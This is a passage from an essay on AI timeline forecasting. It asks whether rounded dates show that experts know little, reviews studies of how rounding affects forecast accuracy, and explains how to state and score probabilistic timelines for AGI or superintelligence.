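3. AI experts therefore know little about when advanced AI will arrive.

A round date shows that a forecaster knows little only if everyone who knows a subject well gives precise answers. If well-informed people only tend to give precise answers, a round date is a clue, and its strength depends on how often they round too. Even a forecaster who knows little can be reliable in one sense, because forecasts with suitably wide ranges can be well calibrated.

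### Do better-informed people give finer answers?

Economic forecasters provide a good test because they have answered the same questions for decades and the outcomes are known. Clements studied 127 people who took part in the quarterly US Survey of Professional Forecasters between 1981 and 2019. He counted a forecast of inflation or unemployment as rounded if it was a multiple of half a percentage point.

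About 73% of the inflation forecasts for the current year had no more than one decimal place. Of those, 23% were multiples of half a point, compared with the 20% expected by chance. That corresponds to a Whipple index of 116, where 100 means no heaping on round numbers. The index for next year's inflation and for unemployment lies between 112 and 123. The waiting times in the small collection of famous AI forecasts had an index of 400.

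Ordinary consumers round much more than these professionals. In a monthly survey Clements uses for comparison, nearly half of 219,181 consumer forecasts of US inflation were multiples of five percentage points. Since professionals presumably know more about inflation, this supports the first step of the argument.

But the same professionals rounded heavily when estimating the probability that US output would fall. For the current quarter, 85% of their answers were multiples of five percentage points, and more than half were multiples of ten. People are used to seeing inflation rates with a decimal place and probabilities without one, so the kind of question may affect rounding more than the forecaster's knowledge does.

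Uncertainty explains little of the professionals' rounding. Those who spread their probabilities over a wider range of outcomes did not reliably round their point forecasts more. Clements had to measure uncertainty about inflation with a slightly different price index, which could hide a weak connection.

Medical researchers round even more. *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* reports how likely scientists in charge of clinical trials thought their own trials were to succeed in various ways. Few people could have been better informed about these trials, yet between 94% and 98% of their forecasts were multiples of five percentage points, apart from a few simple fractions and near certainties.

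The scientists also forecast badly. On average, they gave a 72% chance that a trial would finish on time, but only 13% of the trials did. This does little to support the argument about round dates, because rounding explains little of the error. Rounding to the nearest five points changes a probability by at most 2.5 points, and the scientists were off by an average of 59.

### Do forecasters who round more make larger errors?

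The economists who gave multiples of ten more often tended to have worse Brier scores. Clements ranked them by how often they rounded and by how badly they scored, and the correlation between the two rankings was 0.60 for forecasts of the current quarter and 0.36 for forecasts a year ahead. A correlation of 1 would mean the rankings were identical, and 0 would mean they were unrelated.

These figures depend on what counts as rounding. Clements did not count answers of 0% as rounded, because an economist who says 0% may think a fall in output is extremely unlikely. These answers made up 21% of the current-quarter answers and were usually right, so treating them as unrounded makes people who seldom round look more accurate. If they count as rounded, the correlation for the current quarter disappears (−0.07) and the one for a year ahead falls to 0.15.

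Even a strong correlation would not show that rounding makes forecasts worse, since poor forecasters might just round more often. To separate the effect of rounding from forecasting skill, Clements calculated an unrounded probability from each economist's own forecast of output growth, using only information available at the time. For 27 of the 36 economists with the most forecasts, this calculated probability was more accurate than the one they had given. For 16 of them, it was more than 10% better.

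Clements then simulated economists who used all their information correctly and rounded the result to the nearest ten percentage points 40% of the time. Rounding made their Brier scores less than half a percent worse on average, which is far too little to explain differences of 10%. The real economists lost accuracy mostly because they did not make full use of what they knew, and this would have hurt their forecasts even without rounding.

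### Do AI experts give round dates?

The second step of the argument is largely true of dates five or more years away, such as those in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, but less true of nearer dates. Also, some round dates come from the people who write the questions.

A high rate of rounding supports the argument only if AI experts round more than well-informed people in other fields would when forecasting something equally distant. The economists in Clements's study were forecasting the current year and the next one, and they might also choose multiples of five if asked when US output will double. Their inflation forecasts differ from superintelligence dates in both the type of question and the time horizon, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the forecasters' knowledge.

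### What rounding does to a forecast's accuracy

Rounding can be a bad sign without doing much harm, so it is worth calculating the harm separately. When a forecaster rounds dates to the nearest step of *w* years, the rounding error lies between −*w*/2 and +*w*/2. If every error in that range is equally likely, the average squared error is:

(1/*w*) × ∫ *e*² d*e*, from −*w*/2 to *w*/2, = *w*²/12

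For five-year steps, the variance of the rounding error is 25/12, or about 2.08, so the standard deviation is about 1.44 years. The standard deviation measures typical error, giving extra weight to large errors.

The forecast already has an error of its own, because nobody knows exactly when the AI will arrive. If the two errors are unrelated, their squares add up. A forecast with a standard deviation of *s* years before rounding has one of √(*s*² + *w*²/12) afterwards. The table shows how much larger the typical error becomes:

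| Standard deviation before rounding | One-year steps | Five-year steps | Ten-year steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1% | 23% | 76% |
| 5 years | 0.2% | 4% | 15% |
| 15 years | under 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% |

If a forecast follows a bell-shaped curve, the range between its 10% and 90% years is about 2.6 standard deviations. The rows of the table therefore correspond to ranges of about 5, 13 and 38 years. Most published forecasts of human-level AI have wide ranges. The AI experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, for example, had a 90% range of 71 years, from 2029 to 2100. Rounding a date in the middle of such a range to the nearest five years makes almost no difference.

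Rounding matters much more when a forecaster expects superintelligence around 2028, give or take two years. Changing that forecast to 2030 would lose much of the information the forecaster claims to have.

The calculation makes three assumptions:

- **The forecaster rounds to the nearest step.** Someone who goes from 2036 to 2040 makes a larger error than the formula allows.
- **Every position within a step is equally likely.** If forecasters think only in whole years, the possible errors are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 years, with an average square of 2. This is almost the same as 2.08.
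- **The rounding error is unrelated to the forecast's other errors.** This seems reasonable for one person, but many forecasters may round in the same direction. If a hundred people all believe 2038 and say 2040, taking their average will not remove the error.

Always rounding up adds more error than rounding to the nearest date. With five-year steps, the rounding error lies between 0 and 5 years, making dates 2.5 years too late on average. The average squared error is 5²/3, or 8.3, four times as large as with rounding to the nearest step. For a forecast with a standard deviation of 2 years, the typical error grows by 76% instead of 23%. For one with a standard deviation of 15 years, it still grows by only 2%.

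Averaging forecasts also doesn't remove a consistent bias. If a hundred forecasters with different beliefs round to the nearest five years, their rounding errors mostly cancel, and rounding typically shifts the average by only about 0.14 years. If they all round up to the next multiple of five, the average becomes about 2.5 years too late.

### Coarser versions of 888,328 forecasts

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US military chiefs privately put its chance of success at about 30%. They told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance", which he took to mean that the odds were good. Friedman, Baker and colleagues use this case in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* to introduce a much larger study of how much accuracy is lost when forecasts are vague.

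The study covered 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people in the Good Judgment Project, which took part in forecasting tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015. The agency set 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a particular date. Participants answered with percentages, and each year the project called the top 2% of them superforecasters.

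Friedman and colleagues rounded the forecasts after they were made, dividing the scale from 0% to 100% into equal bins and replacing each forecast with the midpoint of its bin. With three bins, every forecast from 67% to 100% became 83.3%. They then compared the Brier scores for each question before and after rounding. If a group's score rose from 0.160 to 0.200, the loss was 25%.

The numbers of bins match the vocabulary of intelligence reports. "We judge that" divides the scale in two, since it suggests only that a claim is more likely true than false. Low, moderate and high confidence make three bins, and a standard list running from "remote" to "almost certain" makes seven. The table gives the median loss of accuracy across the questions:

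| Forecasters | Seven bins | Three bins | Two bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | 0.2% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| Trained, working in teams | 2.4% | 11.0% | 30.1% |
| Superforecasters | 10.2% | 54.7% | 141.7% |
| All participants | 1.2% | 7.3% | 22.1% |

Coarser bins worsened everyone's scores more, and the best forecasters' scores worsened the most. The superforecasters' percentage changes look large partly because their original scores were so close to zero. If a forecaster gives a 2% chance to an event that does not happen, the score is 0.0004. With seven bins, the 2% becomes 7.1% and the score becomes 0.005, about thirteen times as high but still excellent.

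The position of the bins matters as well as their number. In 2015, US intelligence agencies adopted a different set of seven bins, with narrow ones near 0% and 100% and wider ones for "likely" and "unlikely". With these bins, the superforecasters' median loss was 1.7% instead of 10.2%. Fine steps were most useful where the forecasters were nearly certain.

The formula for rounding dates also helps to explain these results. If a well-calibrated forecaster rounds probabilities in steps of *w*, the expected Brier score rises by about *w*²/12. With seven equal bins, *w* is 1/7 and the score rises by 0.0017, or 1.1% of the participants' average of 0.153. The observed loss was 1.2%. The formula predicts losses of 6% for three bins and 14% for two, compared with observed losses of 7.3% and 22%. The two-bin prediction is too low because the formula assumes that forecasts are spread evenly, whereas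 nearly a fifth of them were exactly 0% or 100%, far from the bin midpoints of 25% and 75%. For Clements's simulation, which rounds to ten points 40% of the time, the formula predicts a loss of about 0.3%, closely matching the simulated result.

Extra detail in a forecast is not necessarily informative. Friedman and colleagues estimated the smallest number of bins to which each participant's forecasts could be rounded without a detectable loss of accuracy. The average superforecaster needed 11.3 bins, each about nine percentage points wide. Participants who more often gave answers other than multiples of ten did not need more bins to preserve their accuracy, once the analysis allowed for overall accuracy and other factors.

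Past accuracy, working in a team, and an hour of training in probability predicted useful precision. Education, mathematical ability, and thinking style added nothing noticeable to the prediction.

### Is the last digit worthless for ordinary forecasters?

Lewis (2020), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, argues that rounding makes all forecasters less accurate, not only the best ones, though for the rest the loss is too small for researchers to detect. A forecaster who cannot reliably tell a 42% chance from a 43% chance may still be right slightly more often than wrong about which of two events is more likely. Rounding both estimates to 40% removes that small advantage.

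Lewis points out that the loss grows with coarser rounding and with the forecaster's skill, as we would expect if all forecasts contain some fine detail and better forecasters' contain more. It seems unlikely that ordinary forecasters think in exactly ten levels and superforecasters in exactly twenty.

The size of the effect supports him. Rounding to the nearest ten percentage points adds only about 0.0008 to a well-calibrated forecaster's expected Brier score. Luck affects scores so much that it would take roughly 3,000 independent forecasts with known outcomes for a loss this small to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out chance. The tournament had only 380 questions, so the lack of a detectable loss for an ordinary participant is weak evidence that there was none.

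A small loss of accuracy can also grow when someone uses the forecast in another calculation. Lewis gives the example of rounding a 12% chance of famine to 10%. An estimate of the benefits of preventing famine that multiplies by this number will be a sixth too low.

Lewis's reasoning has an exception for overconfident people. If someone says 1% when they should say 5%, moving the answer to 7% improves it. Friedman and colleagues found signs of this among participants in general. For forecasts below about 14% or above 86%, using seven bins slightly improved the median score, although it worsened the average.

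Rounding a date does not correct overconfidence. An overconfident forecaster who rounds "2038, give or take two years" to "2040, give or take two years" has moved the range without widening it.

### Why the tournament results transfer only partly

The tournament's participants made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed. In their data, Friedman and colleagues found similar effects whether the question closed sooner or later, but they warn that they cannot tell from these results how useful precision is for forecasts several years ahead. That limit matters here because a forecast date for superintelligence may be decades away.

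The participants also answered many questions and learned the results, so they had a chance to find out whether they could tell a 60% probability from a 70% one. A forecaster who chooses 2043 over 2041 gets no such feedback. The tournament shows that people can have useful fine-grained beliefs about events a few months away, but it provides no evidence that anyone has them about the 2040s.

Another difference is that the tournament participants gave probabilities, while rounding a timeline usually changes a year. To compare the two, we can convert a shift in the date into a change in the probability of arrival. Near the median of a bell-shaped forecast with a standard deviation of 15 years, the probability rises by about 2.7 percentage points a year. Rounding to the nearest five years produces a typical error of 1.44 years, which changes the probability by 3.8 points. Sorting probabilities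 into seven bins produces a similar typical error of 4.1 points, and it reduced the average participant's accuracy very little.

With a standard deviation of 5 years, the same rounding error changes the probability by about 11.5 points, which is more than the typical error of 9.6 points from using three bins. Five-year steps can therefore be harmless or harmful, depending on how much the forecaster knows.

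These comparisons assume that the unrounded year is more accurate on average than the rounded one. If a forecaster has no reason to prefer 2043 to 2045, the difference is noise, and rounding loses nothing. Lewis's argument shows that small amounts of information are worth keeping, but it does not establish that the unrounded year contains any.

### What a reader can infer from one round date

Even harmless rounding could help to identify forecasters who know little. Suppose that half of a group are informed, meaning that they have real evidence about when AI will reach some level, and half are not. Suppose also that 60% of the informed forecasters and 80% of the uninformed ones give round dates. After hearing one round date, a reader should put the chance that the forecaster is informed at:

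(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 43%

The round date has lowered the reader's estimate from 50% to 43%. An unrounded date would have raised it to 67%. These percentages are invented, because nobody seems to have measured how often informed and uninformed AI forecasters round. The next table shows how other percentages would change the result, still starting from 50%:

| Informed who give round dates | Uninformed who give round dates | Chance of being informed after a round date | After an unrounded date |
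|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| 95% | 98% | 49% | 71% |
| 60% | 80% | 43% | 67% |
| 20% | 100% | 17% | 100% |

The second row resembles the clinical trials, where the people with the best information rounded nearly all the time. In such a group, a round answer is almost no evidence of whether a forecaster is informed. The last row shows about the strongest evidence a round date can provide. A fifth of all years end in 0 or 5, so about 20% of informed forecasters would name a round year even if none of them preferred one. If a forecaster has an even chance of being informed, a single round date can therefore hardly lower that chance below 17%.

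Further round dates from the same person add less than the first. If each answer were an independent clue, five round dates would lower the chance from 50% to 19% in the 60% and 80% example. But people have fairly stable rounding habits. If each forecaster either always rounds or never does, the first round date lowers the chance to 43% and later ones add nothing.

The clue also becomes weaker if forecasters know that readers look for it, because anyone can say "2037" instead of "2035" to sound better informed. If enough uninformed forecasters did this, the proportions would approach those in the first row of the table, and readers could no longer use the roundness of a date to judge whether a forecaster is well informed.

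### Better evidence about a forecaster's reliability

The strongest reason to doubt long-range AI forecasts is the conditions under which experts make them, not the round dates. Armstrong and Sotala compared AI timelines with a list of ten conditions, drawn from psychological research, under which experts tend to judge well. These include repetition, quick feedback, a problem that can be divided into parts, and the use of objective methods.

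Armstrong and Sotala found that only one of the ten conditions clearly favored AI forecasters, namely that people expect and tolerate some errors. The conditions depend on the question, however. The same expert faces a much easier task when predicting next year's test scores:

| Condition | A date for superintelligence | A benchmark score next year |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | None until superintelligence arrives | Within about a year |
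| Repetition | One event | Many benchmarks and models |
| Division into parts | Possible, but some necessary parts may be unknown | Forecasters can start from an existing trend |
| Agreement on what to judge | Definitions differ | The benchmark sets the score |

Armstrong and Sotala suggest that experts can improve a difficult forecast by splitting the problem into smaller ones, practicing on related questions that give feedback, and stating their method as a model. They found that a surprisingly large number of the forecasters in their collection had done none of this. A forecaster who can show this kind of work deserves more trust when saying "around 2030" than one who says "October 2031" without it.

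#### Disagreement and wording

The experts in Armstrong and Sotala's collection often gave dates fifty years apart. If two such experts mean the same kind of AI, at least one must be off by 25 years or more, while rounding to the nearest five years moves a date by at most two and a half years. Armstrong and Sotala argue that if people with the same training and experience reach opposite conclusions, those conclusions probably don't come from that background.

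The argument from expert disagreement is weaker if the experts state wide ranges. Two forecasters with medians of 2035 and 2085 may both give a substantial chance to the 2050s, in which case they disagree less than their medians suggest.

The sensitivity of forecasts to question wording is also more worrying than rounding. In the 2023 survey, asking for a year instead of a probability moved the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence by 17 years.

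#### Track records and revisions

A forecaster's record on resolved forecasts is better evidence of reliability than the form of any one forecast. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) describes growing evidence that forecasting skill is stable, so people who have been highly accurate tend to remain so. The study covered two seasons of a geopolitical forecasting tournament.

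Even a short track record can be stronger evidence of whether a forecaster is informed than their use of round dates. Suppose that informed forecasters get 70% of a set of yes-or-no questions right and uninformed ones get 50%. If someone gets eight out of ten right, the chance that they are informed rises from 50% to 84%. Learning that they also give round dates would lower it only to 80%, if 60% of informed forecasters and 80% of uninformed ones give round dates, as assumed earlier.

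A forecaster's track record has to be relevant, though, because success in predicting benchmark scores or other short-term outcomes does not show that the forecaster is right about distant dates.

Readers can judge something of a forecaster's reliability before any outcomes are known by watching how the forecaster revises their predictions. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, found that accurate forecasters tend to revise their beliefs in small, frequent steps. In *Predicting progress*, a preprint on a three-year tournament with 520 participants, those with more intellectual humility (recognizing the limits of one's knowledge) revised their forecasts more often, set better ranges and were more accurate about trends such as armed conflict and carbon dioxide levels.

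This weakens the argument against round dates in one respect. Someone who says "around 2040" because they know nobody can predict the exact year with much confidence may be showing humility, which is associated with accuracy. The tournament did not test whether humble forecasters round more, so the link between rounding and accuracy is only plausible.

Rounding makes the size of small revisions harder to see. If a forecaster who rounds to the nearest five years moves from 2038 to 2037, readers see a jump from 2040 to 2035.

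## How to state a timeline at the right level of detail

The forecast "superintelligence by 2035" leaves out what counts as superintelligence, how likely it is by that year, and what the forecaster expects if it hasn't arrived by then. A forecaster can add all of this in a few sentences without learning anything new about AI, and most of the years in the forecast can still be round numbers.

### Rewriting "superintelligence by 2035"

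The forecaster in this example is imaginary and all her probabilities and years are invented, though her forecast resembles Masayoshi Son's. She is writing at the end of 2026.

Our forecaster starts by choosing an event that other people can check. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes superintelligence as AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Two people could apply this reasonable definition to the same AI and disagree. For AGI, Samotsvety (2023) used a more testable event, the development of a system that can pass a Turing test against a top-5% human with access to experts, while judges try in good faith to identify the machine. Our forecaster chooses a similar event for superintelligence. An independent panel picks fifty fields of intellectual work, and in at least 45 of them, judges who don't know whose work is whose prefer one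 AI system's work to that of the best human specialists. Some people will object that fifty fields are not "virtually all" tasks, but they can still agree on whether the event has happened.

Next, she estimates a 20% chance that the event happens after 2100 or never happens, which leaves 80% for the years up to 2100.

She then assumes that the event does happen by the end of 2100 and names the years by which it would have a 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% chance of having happened. Multiplying each of these probabilities by 0.8 gives the overall chance:

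| Chance if the event happens by 2100 | Year | Overall chance by then |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2030 | 8% |
| 25% | 2034 | 20% |
| 50% | 2044 | 40% |
| 75% | 2056 | 60% |
| 90% | 2075 | 72% |

Assuming the event happens by 2100, her median year is 2044. Her overall probability reaches 50% only in 2050, because she gives a 20% chance that the event does not happen by 2100.

A few days later, without looking at these answers, she estimates the overall chance for a set of fixed years. The two sets of answers will probably differ, since AI researchers in surveys gave later dates when asked for probabilities instead of years. The second column below comes from drawing straight lines between the points in the first table.

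| By the end of | Implied by her years | Her direct answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 8% | 4% | 6% |
| 2035 | 22% | 16% | 19% |
| 2040 | 32% | 28% | 30% |
| 2050 | 50% | 44% | 47% |
| 2075 | 72% | 68% | 70% |
| 2100 | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Her direct answers are lower for every year before 2100, so she should first look for a reason. Perhaps the question about 2035 reminded her of delays in building power stations, which she had ignored when naming years. If so, she should correct the years. If she finds no reason, she can average the two sets of answers.

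A forecaster can test a single probability, such as 19% by the end of 2035, by imagining a bet. She chooses between winning a prize if the event happens by then and winning the same prize if she draws a red ball from an urn where 19 of the 100 balls are red. If she prefers the urn, 19% is too high for her.

After converting the averages back into years, her final forecast is an 80% chance that the event happens by the end of 2100. If it does, the chance is 10% by 2031, 25% by 2035, 50% by 2046, 75% by 2064 and 90% by 2080. The overall chance by the end of 2035 is 19%. Someone else who said "superintelligence by 2035" might have reached 90% by the same steps, so the phrase alone doesn't distinguish the two forecasts.

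### Choosing the grain

A simple rule is to round these years to a step no larger than the forecast's standard deviation. By the rounding-error formula, a step equal to the standard deviation makes the typical error √(1 + 1/12) ≈ 1.04 times as large, so the rule adds at most about 4%. A step half that size adds only about 1%.

Most people don't know the standard deviation of their own forecast, but they can estimate it by dividing the number of years between their 10% and 90% dates by 2.6. This method assumes a bell-shaped forecast, so it is only approximate for a lopsided one.

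| From the 10% date to the 90% date | Standard deviation | Suitable step |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 3 months | a quarter |
| 2.5 years | 1 year | a year |
| 13 years | 5 years | five years |
| 50 years | 20 years | five or ten years |

The rule gives an upper limit on step size. For the widest forecast in the table, it would permit twenty-year steps, but then the forecaster could hardly give any date between 2040 and 2060. Five-year steps are just as easy to say and lose even less precision.

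The rule also applies to the middle of a forecast, but it can allow too much rounding in the early years. In the imaginary forecast, the overall chance rises by 2.4 percentage points a year during the 2030s and by 0.9 points a year between 2050 and 2075. Moving a date by two years therefore changes the probability by nearly 5 points in the 2030s and by less than 2 points in the 2060s. The forecaster should keep 2031, but she can change 2046 to 2045 and 2064 to 2065. Her forecast then uses one-year steps for the near future and five-year steps after that.

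### Accuracy and informativeness

The grain of an estimate also affects how much it tells the listener. In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Yaniv and Foster (1995) describe a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness, since a coarse estimate is more likely to be right but less useful. In one of their experiments, people were told that the United Nations had 159 member countries in 1987 and compared two estimates of that number, "140 to 150" and "50 to 300". 90% preferred "140 to 150", which was close but did not include the correct answer.

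People who give estimates seem to share this preference. In *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, Yaniv and Foster (1997) asked 44 students 42 general-knowledge questions, such as the date of the first transatlantic flight. The students chose how precisely to answer, for example with a century, a decade or an exact year. They would have been right 5% of the time if they had always used the finest scale, and 67% of the time if they had always used the second-coarsest. When they chose a scale for each question, they were right 37% to 56% of the time on every scale except the coarsest, which covered all possible answers. They gave finer answers when they knew more, but on most scales they accepted roughly even odds of being right.

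When students gave ranges that they were 95% sure contained the answer to a general-knowledge question, only 43% of the ranges did. To reach 95%, the typical student would have had to make the ranges 17 times as wide. Widening an AI forecast of "2035 to 2045" by that factor would give a useless range of 1955 to 2125. General-knowledge questions differ too much from AI forecasts for the factor of 17 to carry over, but a "90% range" for superintelligence is probably too narrow as well.

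Yaniv and Foster suggest treating a range as a sign of how large the error is likely to be. When students chose their own scale, about 80% of the correct answers were within one and a half times the range's width of its midpoint. If AI forecasts followed the same pattern, a forecast of "2035 to 2045" would mean about an 80% chance that the true date is within 15 years of 2040.

The timing of rewards also encourages forecasters to be too precise. As Yaniv and Foster point out, listeners can appreciate an informative forecast immediately but can only judge its accuracy later. For superintelligence, the wait could last decades, so a forecaster may get credit for a bold date throughout a career without the forecast ever being checked in that time.

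According to Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008), people who know too little about a question cannot find a level of detail that makes their answer both informative and likely to be right. In their experiments, these people often gave answers that were too precise for them to be confident in. They could avoid this when "don't know" was an option. Survey designers could offer the same option for AI timelines, so that people without a useful date don't have to invent one.

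Rounding a forecast from 2046 to 2045 makes it coarser but no less certain, while widening a range admits more uncertainty. A forecaster who gives a single range has to choose between a narrow one that is probably wrong and a wide one that tells the listener little. Giving five separate years, each with a probability, largely avoids this choice, because the forecaster can be specific about the 2030s and still leave a quarter of the probability for after 2064.

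If people's ranges are too narrow, the rounding rule will lead them to round too finely. This doesn't make their dates less accurate, but listeners may trust those dates too much.

### Saying how far the estimate could move

Forecasters often signal doubt with words such as "roughly", "possible" or "fairly unlikely", which are hard to interpret. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) cites research in which people translated probability words into numbers. The middle half of the answers for "possible", a word Altman used in his forecast of superintelligence, spanned as much as 43 percentage points.

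Lewis recommends giving the best estimate without rounding it and adding how far it would probably move with more thought or evidence, which he calls its resilience. One of his examples is a 12% chance of famine that he would expect to change by 6 points after another five hours of work. Another gives a 95% range for what the median superforecaster would say, which is useful when nobody will ever learn the "right" probability.

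Two estimates can give the same probability but differ in resilience, which is how well they hold up to new information. Someone who gives a coin a 50% chance of landing heads would not change the number after a day of research. But if they gave a 50% chance that it is before noon in a town they have never heard of, a few seconds on the internet would move their estimate to nearly 0% or 100%.

The imaginary forecaster could show how resilient her forecast is by stating how much she expects it to change. Suppose she gives a 19% chance by the end of 2035, and thinks there is a 30% chance that the next year's evidence will raise this to 33% and a 70% chance that it will lower it to 13%. The expected value is still 19% (0.3 × 33% + 0.7 × 13%), but she expects the number to move by about 8 points on average.

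A forecaster should also name the evidence that would change her mind. Sarma and colleagues recommend that planners set such triggers in advance. They suggest reconsidering long timelines if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. Readers who see either happen can then expect a revision and ask for an explanation if none comes.

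### Separating whether from when

The Forecasting Research Institute used a similar structure in a survey of its expert panel, conducted in April and May 2026 and published in June. It asked for the probability that more than half of the panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and then for the year, assuming this happens.

To count as AGI, a system had to be commercially available and outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It was to be compared with human performance in 2025, and could cost at most five times as much to run as equivalent human labor. A footnote to the institute's summary describes a stricter standard, beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. A reader who saw only the footnote would think the dates were for a harder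 achievement.

The median probability was 80% for both experts and superforecasters. Assuming the event happens before 2100, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Under the same assumption, experts gave a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

Multiplying the experts' medians gives an overall chance of AGI of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. A straight line between the last two points reaches 50% in 2057 or 2058. These figures are rough, because the product of two medians is not generally the median of the individual products. Still, anyone who reads "2050" as the date with an even chance of AGI is probably about seven years too early.

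Asking separately whether AGI will arrive and when shows what forecasters disagree about. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 95% chance this century, with a median of 2060 if it happens, and another gives it a 45% chance, with a median of 2040. If a survey asks only for the year by which the overall chance reaches 50%, the first will name a year soon after 2060 and the second can only answer "after 2100 or never". The second then looks far more skeptical about speed, but expects AGI twenty years sooner if it happens. Evidence of a basic obstacle should change the estimate of whether AGI will arrive, while a slowdown in investment may only change the estimate of when.

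The panel's median also doesn't show how uncertain its members are or how much they disagree. Across all the panel's questions, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* attributes about half of the variation in expert forecasts to each person's own uncertainty and half to disagreement between people. If the two halves are equal, a forecast that combines everyone's beliefs has a standard deviation about 1.4 (√2) times a typical member's.

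Asking whether most panelists will agree that AGI exists makes the question possible to settle, but it changes the event being forecast. AGI might exist for a year before most panelists accept it, or they might accept it too early. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticizes a different question to the same panel, which asked what percentage of panelists in 2030 would describe AI progress as rapid. Someone who is sure that 40% will say so should answer "40%", even if they think there is no chance that a majority will. Reading that answer as a 40% probability of rapid progress would be a mistake. The AGI question avoids this problem by asking for the probability of a majority.

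### Scoring a timeline

Nobody can fully score a superintelligence forecast until the event happens, but forecasters can also use the same reasoning to predict nearer milestones. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median year was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. Most of those differences can be tested long before 2047 or 2050.

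Milestones should include real work as well as benchmarks, since a forecaster could predict every benchmark score correctly and still misjudge when AI can replace researchers.

#### Dated revisions

Each revision should have a date and a reason, and the old forecast should stay available. The AI Futures Project does much of this. Its December 2025 update put full automation of coding about three to five years later than its previous model had. AI Futures Project gave as a major reason that it now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues wrote that they intended to keep updating regularly as new evidence came in.

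Forecasters who record their reasons along with a date can later score the two separately. In March 2025, Todd argued that four sources of AI progress would keep working through 2028, and he also published numerical forecasts for the end of 2026. By October 2026, he judged that the argument had held up so far but that the numbers were too low.

Asking the same people the same question again makes revisions easier to interpret, because a change in the panel's membership cannot explain a change in the average. In 2025 and again in 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to rate how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale of technological impact. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

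#### The continuous ranked probability score

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) measures the accuracy of a whole forecast curve. If *F*(*t*) is the forecast probability that the event has happened by time *t*, the score is:

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*t*) − *O*(*t*))² d*t*

Here *O*(*t*) is 0 before the event and 1 from then on. With yearly forecasts, this means adding up each year's squared error, or Brier score, for the question "Has it happened by the end of this year?" Lower totals are better.

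In the following invented example, one forecaster says only "2030", which is scored as a 100% probability for that year. The other gives a probability for each year. The event happens in 2029.

| By the end of | Outcome | "2030" | Squared error | Full forecast | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 10% | 0.01 |
| 2028 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 30% | 0.09 |
| 2029 | 1 | 0% | 1 | 60% | 0.16 |
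| 2030 | 1 | 100% | 0 | 80% | 0.04 |
| 2031 | 1 | 100% | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| **Total** | | | **1.00** | | **0.30** |

For a single date, the CRPS is the number of years by which it missed, here one year. The full forecast scores 0.30 because it assigned a 60% chance to the event happening by 2029. If the event had happened in 2030, the single date would have scored a perfect 0 and the full forecast 0.50. A forecaster who confidently names one date can therefore score better on a single question. But if the probabilities in the full forecast are correct, its expected score is 0.70, compared with 1.20 for always saying "2030".

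For superintelligence, the scorer can add up the yearly scores through 2100. The 20% chance of a later date or of "never" then needs no specific year, because the forecast curve ends at 80%. Scoring before the event happens is less useful, because whoever has given the lowest probabilities so far will always have the lowest score.

The CRPS combines calibration and informativeness in one number, but some methods score them separately. TU Delft OpenCourseWare's *Decision Making Under Uncertainty* gives an example in which experts estimate five figures about Dutch eating habits, with a 5%, 50% and 95% value for each. One expert gives narrow ranges, and only one of the five contains the true answer. This expert scores 1.18 for information but only 0.002 for statistical accuracy, where higher is better on both measures. Another expert gives wider ranges, four of which contain the true answer,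 and scores 0.18 for information and 0.61 for statistical accuracy. The same method could show whether an AI forecaster gives narrow ranges that are usually wrong.

#### Why calibration remains untested

A superintelligence forecast could get a good continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) by luck, because superintelligence will arrive at most once. Scoring the forecast every year from 2027 to 2100 does not create 74 independent tests, because one arrival date determines all the results.

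Near-term milestones provide more results for checking forecasts, but not many. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% range for each of ten independent milestones. If the forecaster is perfectly calibrated, there is a 97% chance that at least six ranges will contain the true date, but a forecaster whose ranges contain it only 60% of the time still has a 63% chance of getting six or more right. Ten results can't reliably distinguish the two, and real AI milestones provide even less evidence because one advance can bring several of them forward.

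Skill on short-term questions may also not carry over to other kinds. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. About a year earlier, AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else happens first. Although this evidence is about machines rather than people, it is a reason not to assume that success at forecasting next year's benchmarks extends to forecasting the 2040s.

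### Objections to detailed forecasts

#### False precision

A table of probabilities can make a guess look like a measurement. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay first published in 2024 and reposted in 2026, makes this objection to estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. It argues that people trust numbers that may be only guesses because they are used to probabilities that come from a tested method. It also argues that governments should not act on a forecast that nobody can justify to the public.

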